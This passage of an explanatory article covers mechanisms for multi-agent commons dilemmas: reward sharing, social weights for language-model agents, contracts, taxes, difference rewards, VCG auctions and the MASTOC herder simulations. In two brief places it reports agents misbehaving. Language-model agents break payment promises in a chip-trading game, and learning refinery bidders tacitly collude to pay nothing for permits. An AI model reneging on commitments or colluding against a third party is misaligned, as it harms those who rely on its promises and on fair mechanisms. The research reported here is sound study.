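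This is why Willis and colleagues set a stricter standard than Apt and Schäfer. They count a dilemma as resolved only if cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the others do, while Apt and Schäfer require only that the best outcome for the group be an equilibrium. The sheep contract meets Apt and Schäfer's standard but not the stricter one. It would meet both if the farmers could choose only between 10 and 12 sheep, because giving away 41% would make 10 the better choice whichever number the other farmer chose.

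Full sharing also weakens the link between an agent's actions and its reward. According to *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for learning agents, this lets some agents benefit from others' work without contributing and makes it hard for any agent to tell which of its own actions increased the reward. If ten herders share all their earnings equally, each keeps only a tenth of what its own flock earns, so it has little reason to tend the flock.

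### A social weight for language models

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, apply the same idea to language-model agents at the moment they decide, without retraining them. Each agent chooses the action with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × own reward + λ × average reward of the group.

The social weight λ runs from 0, for a selfish agent, to 1, for an agent that cares only about the average reward. Apt and Schäfer showed that other formulas for altruism, including this one, are equivalent to their own. The exception is λ = 1, which gives everyone equal weight, because their parameter α can only approach equal weight.

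In their test, *n* agents share a resource with a capacity *C*, such as a limit on how many requests a group of programs can send to an outside service. An agent that demands *x* units earns *x*, minus an equal share of a penalty if total demand exceeds the capacity. The total penalty is β for each unit of excess. Past the capacity, one more unit earns the agent 1 − β/*n* and changes the group's average by (1 − β)/*n*. If β lies between 1 and *n*, the agent gains while the group loses. The weighted sum stops rising when

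λ = (*n* − β)/(*n* − 1).

The cow example fits this formula, with a gain of 1, a total loss of 2 and ten herders. Its threshold is 8/9, which gives an agent the same weights as keeping a fifth of its reward. The threshold is below 1 because the penalty begins abruptly. Each unit of demand beyond the capacity lowers the group's reward by β − 1, so the reward has a sharp corner at its peak, whereas in Apt and Schäfer's commons the peak is flat.

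Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the prediction on five small language models, including Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Each episode had five agents, a capacity of 20 and 20 steps, and λ was raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With β = 1.6, the formula gives a threshold of 0.85. Demand exceeded the capacity most of the time when λ was low, and the sharpest improvement came near the predicted threshold. Some models improved gradually over the middle range, while others kept exceeding the capacity until λ had almost reached the threshold and then changed abruptly. The group's reward rose over the same range. The agents kept total demand close to the capacity, so the improvement didn't come simply from demanding too little.

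Raising β to 3 lowers the predicted threshold to 0.5. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested this version only on Phi-3.5-mini. The group was persistently over capacity below 0.5 and stayed within capacity from 0.5 upwards. A heavier penalty makes overuse worse for everybody, but agents then need less concern for one another to avoid it.

The language models had a small part in these decisions. A model proposed a few possible demands, and a fixed formula scored them and chose the highest-scoring one. The formula predicted the group's reward from a running average of the agents' earlier demands. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the scoring rule works with imperfect suggestions, but weak evidence about whether a language model would weigh the group's interests by itself. The experiment also matches the theory less closely than it appears to, because the programmed score for an agent's own interest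 counted only the size of its demand, not its share of the penalty.

Mumcu and Yilmaz point out that the method depends on a reasonably accurate estimate of the group's welfare. This is easy to get when demand is a number and much harder in open-ended work. If the estimate is noisy or late, the agents may overuse the resource even with a high λ. The five agents in the test were also all alike. In a mixed group, the agents that can do the most damage might need a higher weight than the rest.

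### Who would sign, and who would enforce it

A designer who builds all the agents can set their weights without anyone's consent. If the herders belong to different owners, they have to agree to a transfer, and someone has to enforce it.

Two sheep farmers at the equilibrium where each grazes 12 sheep would both gain by signing an equal contract. At the other equilibrium, with herds of 13 and 11, the farmer with 13 would lose 0.2 by signing it and would want better terms. A farmer who believes that the neighbour will graze 10 sheep regardless has even less reason to sign. Willis and colleagues accept that in games of this kind, where the best choice depends on what the others do, no transfer contract can appeal to every agent whatever it believes.

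In a larger group, each herder would prefer to stay out of the contract while the others sign it. Suppose nine of the ten cow owners pool their earnings and share them equally. An extra cow would cost the nine more than it brought in, so they add none. The tenth herder adds a cow and gains 0.8, while each of the nine loses 0.2. The nine are still better off than they would be without a contract, when all ten would get −1, but each of them would rather be the outsider. A clause that cancels the contract unless all ten sign removes that temptation, because a herder who refuses then leaves everyone, including itself, with −1.

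Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had language-model agents write such contracts. The agents played four standard social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, rather than a pasture game, with instructions to maximise their own points. Each agent proposed payments that depended on what the players did, and the agents voted on which proposal to use. On a scale from 0 (everybody acts selfishly) to 1 (everybody cooperates), the average score rose from 0.07 without contracts to 0.80 with them. With contracts, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, run without step-by-step reasoning, averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everybody had cooperated, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and was sometimes too generous.

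Tewolde and colleagues also explain two ways contracts can fail. They cite a 2005 proof by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that players who can each promise payments without the other's agreement will not reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Even when a contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it, there is still an equilibrium in which they all reject it and act selfishly, because a herder loses nothing by refusing if the others are going to refuse.

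Willis and colleagues list reputation, courts, and "smart contracts" (code that makes the payments automatically) as ways to enforce reward transfers. They also mention agents that act through programs the other side can inspect beforehand. The enforcer needs to know less than the designers in the previous section. It must see what each herder earned, but it doesn't have to count sheep or know how the price depends on their number. If the herders share everything equally, the number of herders alone determines the right proportion. Hidden earnings would defeat the scheme, though, and the more a herder has to give away, the more it gains by selling a few sheep in secret. The police agent on Dawes's collective farm was there to solve this problem.

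Language-model agents don't always pay what they promise either. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, paired identical models in a board game where players need each other's coloured chips to cross to the far corner. When players could only promise to pay for each other's moves later, they failed to pay 32% of the time on average, by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. Contracts carried out by a program raised the players' joint score from 77% of the maximum to 89%.

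Contracts written in ordinary language did worse than programmed contracts or no contract at all. On boards where each player needed the other, both players reached the goal in 79% of games with programmed contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with ordinary-language contracts, which a judge model had to interpret at every turn. The players agreed to cover about as many moves in both kinds of contract, but with the ordinary-language ones they became less willing to make the further trades they still needed.

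Wyse and colleagues also let players sign contracts giving away some of their final points, which comes close to a reward transfer. Across all types of contract, agents accepted 86% of the time. But when one player could finish without help and the other couldn't, 39% of the boards produced contracts that transferred points to only one side. Stronger players who made a take-it-or-leave-it offer came out 7.4 points ahead on average, in a game that awards 20 for reaching the goal. A herder with a private meadow to fall back on would have the same advantage over neighbours who depend on the common.

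## Charging each herder for the harm done to others

Reward transfers give every herder a stake in what the others earn. Under a charge, each herder instead keeps its own earnings but pays for the damage its animals do. Governments levy such charges on polluters, and a designer of artificial agents can subtract them from each agent's reward.

### A tax on each sheep

When the two sheep farmers graze 10 sheep each, the price of every sheep falls at a rate of about 0.158 per sheep added, so the neighbour's ten lose about 1.58 in total. (The loss from a whole eleventh sheep is slightly higher, at 1.62.) Suppose each farmer pays a tax of 1.58 per sheep. The tenth sheep is still worth keeping because it adds 1.77 to its owner's earnings before tax, but an eleventh would add only 1.38, less than the tax. With the tax, herds of 10 each are an equilibrium. Because sheep come in whole numbers, herds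 of 11 and 9 are also an equilibrium, with the same total.

Economists call a charge for harm done to others a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. In Gibbons's condition for the village green, the factor 1/*N* counts only a farmer's own share of the damage, and the tax adds the rest. The share that falls on others grows from half with two farmers to nine tenths with ten, when the tax rises to 2.85 on a sheep that sells for 3.16.

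The tax alone leaves the farmers worse off. Each earns 31.6, pays 15.8 in tax and keeps 15.8. Without the tax, each grazes 12 sheep and earns 29.4. The farmers therefore gain only if each gets back more than 13.6, about 86% of the tax they paid. If inspectors cost a fifth of the revenue, the farmers would be better off overgrazing without the tax.

The refund must not depend on how many sheep a farmer grazes. If the collector splits the revenue equally, a farmer who pays 1.58 for an extra sheep gets half of it back, and the two farmers end up with about 11 sheep each. The collector can avoid this by giving each farmer either a fixed sum or the tax the other paid. In a large group, the problem with an equal split nearly disappears because each farmer gets back only a small fraction of their own payment.

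Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a tax needs a central authority that can price the harm quite accurately and make everybody pay. On the sheep pasture, setting the tax too low does less damage than setting it too high. If fractions of a sheep are allowed, a tax of 1 leaves about 21.7 sheep and a collective reward of 62.5, close to the best possible 63.2. A tax of 3 cuts the total to 14.6 sheep and the collective reward to 57.2, below the 58.8 the farmers get with no tax.

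### Bob, Alice and a hundred cows

In a puzzle in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, two farmers tax each other. Bob and Alice own equal shares of a common that can support 100 cows, and a cow sells for $12. Bob has fixed costs of $10 and spends $5 on each cow, while Alice has fixed costs of $7 and spends $7 on each cow. Both pay a set price per cow into a kitty, which they divide equally. One of them proposes the price, the other chooses how many cows to graze at that price, and the proposer has to graze the rest.

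Alice and Bob start with 50 cows each and a price of zero, which gives Bob a profit of $340 and Alice $243. Alice then proposes a price of $6 per cow. Bob still makes $1 on each cow after the payment, so he takes all 100 and pays $600 into the kitty. Bob ends up with $390 and Alice, who has no cows, with $293.

| Price per cow | Bob's cows | Alice's cows | Bob's profit | Alice's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
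| $0 | 50 | 50 | $340 | $243 |
| $4 | 70 | 30 | $400 | $223 |
| $6 | 100 | 0 | $390 | $293 |
| $7 | 100 | 0 | $340 | $343 |
| $7 | 0 | 100 | $340 | $143 |

The $4 row is a practice step in the puzzle and doesn't show Bob's best choice. At $7, Bob makes $340 however many cows he takes. If he is friendly, he would take all 100 and leave Alice with $343, but if he is spiteful, he would take none and leave her with $143. At $6, he has a self-interested reason to choose what is best for both of them.

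The rules of this puzzle fix the herd at 100 cows, so nobody can overgraze. The price only determines who owns the cows, and the $100 gain comes from moving 50 of them to the farmer who raises each one for $2 less. A tax on the sheep farmers is meant to control how many sheep there are. Who owns the sheep doesn't matter, because the farmers have identical costs.

In the puzzle's second half, Bob and Alice sell five sixths of their shares to an investor, who keeps no cattle, takes five sixths of the kitty and insists on a price of at least $4. With 50 cows each at that price, Bob's profit falls from $340 to $173 and Alice's from $243 to $76. They can recover some of the loss by themselves if Bob takes all the cows and pays Alice between $50 and $150 to give hers up.

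### The difference reward

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* treats tolls and taxes as a special case of giving each agent a new goal. Wolpert and Tumer proposed one such goal, the wonderful life utility, named after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. It is the collective reward minus what the collective reward would have been without the agent's action. Most researchers now call it the difference reward.

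For a farmer with *a* sheep whose neighbour has *b*, the difference reward is

(*a* + *b*) × √(30 − *a* − *b*) − *b* × √(30 − *b*).

The first term is the collective reward. The second is what the neighbour would earn alone on the pasture with the same *b* sheep, which the farmer cannot change. So any change that raises the farmer's difference reward raises the collective reward by the same amount. If both farmers graze 10 sheep each, the two terms are 63.2 and 44.7, and each farmer gets a difference reward of about 18.5. A farmer who moves to 13 while the neighbour stays at 10 lowers their own difference reward to 16.1.

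The same 18.5 also equals the farmer's earnings of 31.6 minus the 13.1 that its flock costs the neighbour. The tax took more, 15.8, because it charged every sheep at the rate for the last one. The cost to the neighbour actually rises with each sheep, from 1.13 for the first to 1.54 for the tenth.

A tax of 1.58 is also right only near the target. If the neighbour grazes 15, a taxed farmer grazes 7, for a total of 22. A farmer who receives the difference reward grazes 5, because its best choice always brings the total to 20.

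But under the difference reward, as under equal sharing, any split of the 20 sheep that the cap allows is an equilibrium, even 15 and 5, so the reward does not specify how to divide them fairly.

### Why not simply share the total?

A shared team reward, which gives every agent the full collective reward, leads to the same optimum, but agents struggle to pick out the effect of their own actions. Subtracting the second term removes much of the noise that the other agents create.

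Wolpert and Tumer measured the effect with a version of the El Farol bar problem, the economist Brian Arthur's puzzle about overcrowding. Every week, each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with *y* visitors was worth *y* × e^(−*y*/6) to the group. This value is highest at six visitors and falls towards zero as more come. The agents learned from the rewards they had received in earlier weeks, and Wolpert and Tumer compared three kinds of reward over 50 runs.

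When each agent received an equal share of its own night's value, much as herders keep their own earnings, the group did badly and got worse as the agents learned. The shared team reward and the difference reward both led to the best possible result, but the team reward was much slower. It took 1,250 weeks when only one night counted, five times as long as the difference reward, and 6,500 weeks when all seven nights counted equally, more than 30 times as long. The difference reward also required less information, since an agent needed to know only how many others had come on its own night.

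The best result was unfair to most agents. Six went on each of six nights, and the other 132 all went on the seventh, which was then worth almost nothing. Difference rewards gave those 132 no reason to switch nights, because one more visitor on any other night would have lowered the group's total.

Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) ran the comparison on a grazing problem in *Multi-Agent Credit Assignment in Stochastic Resource Management Games*. Twenty herders each graze up to six animals on land with room for 80. Each animal gains $1,000 in value if the total is within capacity, and $15 less for every animal over 80. If all twenty herders graze four animals and one adds a fifth, that herder gains $925 and the others lose $1,140 in total. The agents learned over 20,000 rounds, making either one or twelve grazing decisions per round.

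| What the agents learned from | Share of the best collective reward, one decision | Share of the best collective reward, twelve decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | 65% | 62% |
| Shared team reward | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Difference reward | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Nothing (random choices) | 75% | 75% |

Selfish learners did worse than agents that chose at random. They ended up with about 117 to 119 animals on the land, out of an allowed maximum of 120. Agents trained with the team reward and those trained with the difference reward ended up performing almost equally well, but those with the difference reward learned faster.

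The gap was wider in a harder problem, where 100 shepherds had to divide themselves among nine pastures with room for four herds each. Agents with the difference reward reached 82% of the best collective reward, while agents with the team reward reached 61%, barely above the 59% for random choices. The best solution again sacrifices most of the group, putting four shepherds on each of eight pastures and the other 68 on the ninth.

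To calculate a difference reward, the designer needs a formula for the collective reward that also works for situations that never happened. Mannion and colleagues warn that no one may have that formula in more complex problems. They also tried giving selfish learners a strong built-in preference for grazing exactly four animals. These learners reached 99% of the optimum, but a designer has to know the right number of animals already to give them that preference. Recent work tries to learn the reward from data instead. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) did this in an apple-picking commons, and the learned reward is smaller for eating an apple where few others are left. Other methods, such as COMA and QMIX, split a team reward among the agents that earned it, but *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) notes that they don't find the right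 reward by themselves.

The designer also has to know whom each agent influences. In a second bar experiment, Wolpert and Tumer gave each "leader" two followers who always went on the same night as the leader. When the calculation removed the leader but left its followers in place, leaders learned to pick the wrong night and the group's reward fell. They then had the system find agents whose choices moved together and remove them from the calculation together, and the group soon reached the best possible reward. If two herders on a common always follow a third, the third herder's difference reward has to count the damage from all three herds.

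### Asking the herders what the pasture is worth

The discussion so far assumes that the designer knows what each sheep earns. If only the farmers know this, the designer has to ask them, and a farmer may lie to get more grass. With independent farmers, the designer therefore needs auctions or other ways of getting honest answers. Wolpert and Tumer point out that these are unnecessary when the designer builds the agents.

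The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, is the standard device. Each farmer reports how much every possible outcome is worth to it, an outcome here being a pair of herd sizes. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. Under the usual payment rule, each farmer then pays

(the most the others could have had without this farmer) − (what the others get in the chosen outcome).

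If both sheep farmers are honest, the mechanism sets the total at 20 sheep, for example 10 each. Without the first farmer, the second would graze 15, the most the rules allow, and earn 58.1. With the first farmer present, the second earns 31.6, so the first pays the difference, about 26.5. The second farmer pays the same amount.

Suppose the first farmer claims that its sheep are worth twice their real price. The mechanism gives it 15 sheep and the neighbour none. The farmer earns 58.1 but must pay the 58.1 that the neighbour could have earned. It is left with nothing, when it would have kept 5.15 by reporting the real price.

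Under this payment rule, honesty is always a farmer's best choice. After paying, a farmer has its own earnings plus the others' reported earnings, minus an amount that its own report cannot affect. It therefore does best when the mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest sum of these earnings, which happens when the farmer tells the truth.

VCG and the difference reward both compare the actual outcome with one in which a farmer is missing. The difference reward holds the neighbour's herd at the same 10 sheep, whereas under VCG the neighbour can adjust the herd to use the freed pasture.

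| Both farmers graze 10 | Neighbour's earnings without the farmer | Charge | What the farmer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 1.58 a sheep | not used | 15.81 | 15.81 |
| Difference reward | 44.72 (still 10 sheep) | 13.10 | 18.52 |
| VCG | 58.09 (now 15 sheep) | 26.47 | 5.15 |

If the mechanism chose herds of 15 and 5 instead, the farmer with 15 would pay 42.3 and the other 10.7, and each would again keep 5.15. For identical farmers, VCG removes the unfairness that the difference reward leaves, but it takes most of what each farmer earns. Ng and colleagues give the standard result that no honest agent ends up below zero as long as all the values are zero or more. A farmer who earned 29.4 before the mechanism would still be much worse off with 5.15.

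The payment rule also doesn't depend on who had the resource first. Ng and colleagues show this with the sale of a good. If an owner values a field at 60 and a would-be buyer values it at 50, the owner has to pay 50 to keep the field. The designer can exempt both sides from payment when no sale takes place, but the mechanism then needs outside money when one does. If the buyer values the field at 60 and the owner values it at 50, the buyer pays 50 and the owner receives 60. A family that has always grazed a common would have the same reason as the owner to object to paying.

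Regrowth adds another difficulty, because a herder has to value this season's choice partly by its effect on later seasons. In the mechanism Ng and colleagues propose, agents report at every step how much each combination of actions is worth to them, counting the rewards they expect later and subtracting the payments they expect to make later. They prove that honest reporting is each agent's best choice if the others are honest too, which is a weaker guarantee than the one for a single decision.

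All the agents must also calculate the values they report in the same way. Ng and colleagues imagine a treasure at the end of a tunnel that fits only one agent. The treasure is worth 100 to one agent and 90 to another, so if both report those values, the first goes in and pays 90. But if the first agent subtracts that payment beforehand and reports only the 10 it expects to keep, while the second still reports 90, the second goes in and pays 10.

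### Permits, and bidders who learn not to bid

An authority can also fix the number of sheep and let trading set the price, instead of setting the price itself. It issues a limited number of permits, one per sheep, which the herders can trade. Ng and colleagues trace the idea to the economist Ronald Coase. If the authority hands out every permit and trading costs nothing, the permits should end up with the herders who can make the best use of them.

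With 20 permits, the sheep farmers cannot overgraze. If each gets 10 free, each earns 31.6 and has no reason to trade, since a permit is worth the same to both. If the authority auctions the permits and both farmers bid what a sheep sells for, the authority collects the full 63.2 and leaves the farmers nothing. But if Bob and Alice have 50 permits each, Bob would buy all of Alice's at any price between $5 and $7, the same range in which their kitty benefits both of them.

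Ng and colleagues tested pollution permits in a simulation of two oil refineries. Each refinery makes 20 cents on a litre of fuel and can produce up to 100 million litres a day, but the second emits twice as much greenhouse gas per litre. With no charge, both run at full capacity and together emit about 303,000 tons a day. A charge of $190 a ton reduces this to about 28,700 tons. Setting a charge requires estimating the harm a ton of emissions does to society, in dollars, so they instead capped emissions at 15,000 tons and let the refineries bid for permits.

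They sold the permits in five lots of 3,000. The highest bidder won each lot and paid the other refinery's bid, which is how VCG works for a single item. At first, both refineries bid what the extra fuel would earn them.

| Lot | First refinery bids | Second refinery bids | Winner | Winner pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.4m | $6.1m | First | $6.1m |
| 2 | $1.6m | $6.1m | Second | $1.6m |
| 3 | $1.6m | $2.4m | Second | $1.6m |
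| 4 | $1.6m | $0.9m | First | $0.9m |
| 5 | $1.0m | $0.9m | First | $0.9m |

The cleaner refinery won 9,000 permits and the dirtier one won 6,000. The auction raised $11.2 million, or about $750 a permit. The cleaner refinery produced more fuel but made less profit, $3.1 million compared with $5.3 million, mainly because it had to outbid its rival for the expensive first lot.

Ng and colleagues then replaced the fixed bids with agents that learned by trial and error. When each agent learned from its own profit, the average price fell to about $100 a permit and each refinery made around $9 million. When both learned from their joint profit, the price fell to zero. Both bid nothing on the first lot, and the auction picked a winner at random. The winner then bid nothing on the second lot so that the other could have it, and they took the remaining lots in a fixed order. The agents never communicated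 and could see only how many permits each held.

The cap still held when the refineries colluded. They bought 15,000 permits between them, split them 9,000 to 6,000 as before, and kept the full $19.5 million that the fuel was worth. Only the seller lost, because the agents had learned to act for a group that did not include it. Herders trained on their collective reward could do the same to a village that auctions grazing permits. The grass would be safe, but the village would have no revenue to return or to spend on inspectors.

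Each refinery in a third pair learned from its own profit minus its rival's. The price settled at around $550, and the refineries sometimes paid more for permits than the fuel would earn, because letting the rival win them cheaply would have reduced their profit relative to the rival's even more.

Ng and colleagues call enforcement a key limitation of their proposal. On a platform built for the purpose, the operator can refuse any action the mechanism has not approved and collect payment automatically. They see no fundamental way to impose the mechanism on powerful agents outside such a platform. They also assume the agents are roughly equal. VCG adds up everybody's reported values, so if one herder's gains outweigh everyone else's losses, the mechanism will give that herder the pasture.

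## Simulated herders with cows in the MASTOC model

Taxes and difference rewards change what a herder earns, but people also take less than they could because they care about their neighbours, want to return a favour or feel uneasy about having more than everyone else. Schindler (2010) built motives like these into the simulated herders of *MASTOC* (Multi-Agent System of the Tragedy Of the Commons). This NetLogo model is the closest computer version of Hardin's story, with herders, cows and an open pasture that can permanently run out of grass.

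### One year on the pasture

The pasture is a square of 33 by 33 patches, or 1,089 in all, and each patch either has grass or is bare. The main runs had three herders. Each step of the simulation is a year, with events in a fixed order:

1. Each herder adds one cow, removes one or leaves the herd as it is.
2. The cows graze. A cow goes to the nearest patch with grass, eats it bare and moves on until it has had enough, which takes one or two patches in the main runs. If the grass runs out first, the hungry cow leaves the pasture.
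3. Some of the bare patches grow back.

The model assumes that owners sell hungry cows in time and lose no money on them, so overgrazing costs them less than it would cost a real herder whose cow starved.

Regrowth follows a logistic curve, so it depends on both how much grass is left and how much bare ground it can spread into. If a share *v* of the pasture has grass, yearly regrowth is proportional to *v* × (1 − *v*). Regrowth is fastest when half the pasture has grass, slow when the pasture is nearly full or nearly bare, and stops permanently once all the grass is gone.

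Before the herders decide, the program works out what each of them would get from every possible combination of decisions. With three herders and three choices each, there are 27 combinations. The basic payoff follows Hardin:

basic payoff = gain from the herder's own decision − the herder's share of the cost to the pasture.

The cost is the monetary value of the grazing that the pasture will lose next year because of all the herders' combined decisions. If the herders cut their herds, the pasture gains grazing and the cost becomes a benefit. Hardin was vague about both quantities. In MASTOC, the payoff depends on both the current size of the herds and the change in size.

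The calculation covers only the next year. A selfish herder who also cared about the grass ten years from now might sometimes hold back, but MASTOC has no such herder, so when its selfish herders ruin the pasture, short-sightedness may be part of the reason.

### Seven dispositions

Each herder has seven dispositions, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Cooperativeness, *c*, changes the payoff to

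(1 − *c*) × own payoff + *c* × sum of everyone's payoffs.

The herder counts its own payoff once and everyone else's *c* times. When *c* is 0 the herder is selfish, and when *c* is 1 it cares only about the collective reward. For values of *c* below 1, this is equivalent to Apt and Schäfer's weighting, with *c* = α/(1 + α).

In the ten-herder example, an extra cow raises its owner's reward by 0.8 and lowers the group's total by 1, so the owner stops wanting it once *c* reaches about 0.44. The same threshold was 8/9 on Mumcu and Yilmaz's scale because their formula uses the group's average reward instead of the sum. A "social weight" of one half therefore means much more concern for others in MASTOC than in their experiment.

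The program then adjusts this payoff for the other six dispositions.

| Disposition | What it does to the herder's payoff | Usual effect on the pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness towards oneself | Lowers it when others earn more | Harmful |
| Fairness towards others | Lowers it when others earn less | Helpful |
| Negative reciprocity | Raises it for adding a cow if others added one last year | Harmful |
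| Positive reciprocity | Raises it for removing a cow if others removed one last year | Helpful |
| Conformity | Raises it for whatever the group has usually done | Harmful |
| Risk aversion | Raises it for the action with the least bad worst case | Helpful |

The two fairness terms come from a 1999 theory by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike being worse off than others and also dislike being better off.

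Each adjustment can add at most 100% of the basic payoff. If all the other herders added a cow last year and negative reciprocity is 1, the basic payoff for adding a cow doubles. If half of them removed a cow and positive reciprocity is 0.5, the basic payoff for removing one rises by 25%. Conformity depends on all past decisions. If half of them left the herd unchanged, a quarter added a cow and a quarter removed one, then with conformity set to 0.4 the basic payoff rises by 20% for leaving the herd unchanged and by 10% for each of the other choices.

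In MASTOC, a herder can punish an overgrazing neighbour only by adding a cow of its own, which takes grass from everybody, including any herder who held back. This helps explain why negative reciprocity usually does harm.

The teaching model in *Agent-based models* has only one such setting, greediness, and it means something different. Farmers in that model measure their profit by the average health of all the cows on the common, so their interests don't conflict. A greedy farmer keeps adding cows after the average starts to fall, while a charitable one stops at once. Greediness therefore controls how slowly farmers react to a decline, and the pasture's collapse at a greediness of 70 is not a social dilemma in Dawes's sense.

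### What happened to the grass

With all seven dispositions at zero, the herders depleted the pasture every time. Schindler tried 24 combinations of starting conditions, which changed only how long the pasture lasted. The three herders began with one cow each, with ten each, or with 5, 15 and 25. The cows needed one patch or two, the pasture started fully or half covered, and the grass grew back faster or slower.

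Next, the herders had cooperativeness, fairness towards others, positive reciprocity and risk aversion at full strength. The pasture now survived under all 24 combinations, and the number of cows usually settled between six and nine. In a few of the more extreme cases, the herders removed every cow.

Those last cases count as successes because success in MASTOC means using the grass sustainably, however few cows it feeds. Nine cows that each eat two patches a year clear only 18 of the 1,089 patches, less than 2% of the land. Under a measure based on the collective reward, such light use would also count as a shortfall, and a run with no cows would score no better than a ruined pasture.

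A more lifelike mix of dispositions gave a similar result. The herders were fairly cooperative and averse to risk, cared more about fairness to themselves than to others, returned favours more readily than they retaliated, and conformed little. They started with 5, 15 and 25 cows. Schindler then moved all seven dispositions step by step towards the values expected to do harm. The pasture survived the first few steps, but the herds and the grass went through widening cycles, and further steps made the pasture collapse. The cycles probably arose because the herds grew until the restraining dispositions took over, just before the damage became permanent.

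In the successful runs of this series, at least 9 to 12 cows stayed on the land permanently, and only 1.6% to 6.9% of it was bare. On a logistic curve, grass regrows at about a sixteenth of its maximum rate when 1.6% of the pasture is bare and about a quarter when 6.9% is, so the pasture could have fed many more animals. With slower regrowth and a different mix of dispositions, the model settled into a more heavily grazed state, with at least 12 cows and at least 14% of the land bare. At 14% bare, grass regrows at about half its maximum rate.

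*Cooperation Is Not Enough*, by Schill, Wijermans and colleagues (2016), is mainly about the same problem. They built a simulation informed by experiments in which people shared a resource. In those experiments, groups that cooperated still sometimes took too much or too little. Schill and colleagues conclude that users also need ecological knowledge and ways to deal with uncertainty about the resource. MASTOC can't test this, because its herders calculate next year's regrowth from the exact formula.

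MASTOC's runs also leave out the mixed groups that make real commons difficult. All the herders in a run have the same dispositions, although the program could give each its own. We therefore can't learn from the results whether two considerate herders can save a pasture they share with a selfish one.

### When a helpful disposition stops helping

To isolate the effect of each disposition, Schindler took two mixes that only just sustained the pasture and changed one of the seven dispositions at a time instead of all together. Each disposition went from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, giving 77 settings per mix. The share of successful runs often rose and fell irregularly as a disposition grew stronger, and the same change could have different effects in the two mixes.

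Suppose the herders in the ten-herder example are moderately cooperative, with *c* at 0.5. If nobody else is adding a cow, a herder's payoff for adding one is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1, or −0.1, so the herder doesn't add it. If all the herders have always added cows, conformity raises that payoff by up to 0.8, and a conformity of just over 0.125 makes the extra cow worthwhile again. In a group with a history of removing cows, the same conformity would favour removing more. Whether conformity hurts the pasture therefore depends partly on how the group behaved before.

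This example shows how one disposition can override another, but it doesn't explain the particular ups and downs in MASTOC. Schindler thought the boundary between success and failure curves through a seven-dimensional space, with one dimension for each disposition, and that the model was too complex to explain much further.

Some of the smaller rises and falls may be noise. Each setting had 43 runs, a sample size chosen for success rates near 10% or 90%. For a true success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about ±15 percentage points. Schindler put the probability that the whole pattern arose by chance at near zero, but some individual changes within it could still be due to chance.

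### How the herders settle on one outcome

To turn the payoffs into decisions, the program passes the table of 27 combinations to Gambit, a free package for solving games, which searches for every Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium can be mixed, meaning that a herder chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. For each set of actions that the herders might use in an equilibrium, Gambit solves the equations that the probabilities must satisfy.

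The work grows quickly with the number of herders. One herder with three actions has seven possible sets (any one action, any two, or all three), so three herders have up to 343 combinations of sets and eight herders have more than 5.7 million. This is one reason the main runs had only three herders, though trial runs with up to eight gave similar results.

Many of the games have several equilibria. MASTOC discards any equilibrium if another would be better for every herder, then picks one of the rest at random. The three herders then play their parts in that equilibrium.

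Under this rule, the program chooses for all the herders at once, so they never misread each other, as the sheep farmers who shared all their earnings could. They also never get stuck in an equilibrium when all of them would prefer another.

Selfish herders ruined the pasture even with perfect coordination, which makes the depletion result more convincing. The successes are less convincing because they show that considerate herders can sustain the pasture if their equilibrium has already been chosen. Real herders would have to choose one themselves, through talk, habit or trust.

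The random choice may also explain some of the irregular results. When the pasture is close to collapse, a few draws that favour larger herds could push the grass past the point of recovery, while with luckier draws the same herders would keep the pasture alive. Schindler defended the rule by arguing that game theorists have no agreed way to choose among equilibria, that different methods can give contradictory answers, and that the outcome real people reach depends on unpredictable events. This defence is reasonable, but the rule means that a success rate in MASTOC depends on both the herders' dispositions and how the program chooses for them.

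A simpler version of the model gives partial evidence that the broad result doesn't depend on a program that finds an equilibrium for everyone. In *A simple Multi-Agent System of the Tragedy Of the Commons (MASTOC-s)*, Schindler (2012) dropped the central calculation and had each herder react to its situation by its own rules, which takes less computation and, in Schindler's view, is much more natural. Purely selfish herders still depleted the common, and herders with other preferences could still sustain it, depending on how those preferences were set.

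### Language models in charge of the cows

In both versions, Schindler decided how much each herder cared about the others. *MASTOC-LLM* (Tuoti, 2026) instead has three large language models manage herds on a shared grassland, without setting their cooperativeness or sense of fairness. Any concern they show for the group has to come from their training and the text they read.

According to the *MASTOC-LLM* entry in CoMSES Net's online model library, NetLogo still simulates the pasture. Every round, it sends the state of the grass, the herd sizes, the payoffs and any messages to a second program, which turns them into a prompt for each herder. The prompt includes how much of the resource is left, how many cows the herder owns and what its neighbours have been doing. The experimenter can also give each herder a rolling memory of recent rounds and let it read messages from its neighbours.

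The language model replies with −1, 0 or +1 for the change in its herd size, plus a short explanation. If communication is on, it also writes a message to the other herders. Each herder can run on a different company's model.

Tuoti wanted to know whether the herders would develop the kind of self-government that Ostrom found among real users of commons, with mutual monitoring, penalties that start small and rules that the users revise. Monitoring is easy because the prompt includes what the neighbours do. Penalties are harder because, beyond complaining or threatening in a message, a herder can act against a neighbour only by changing the size of its own herd.

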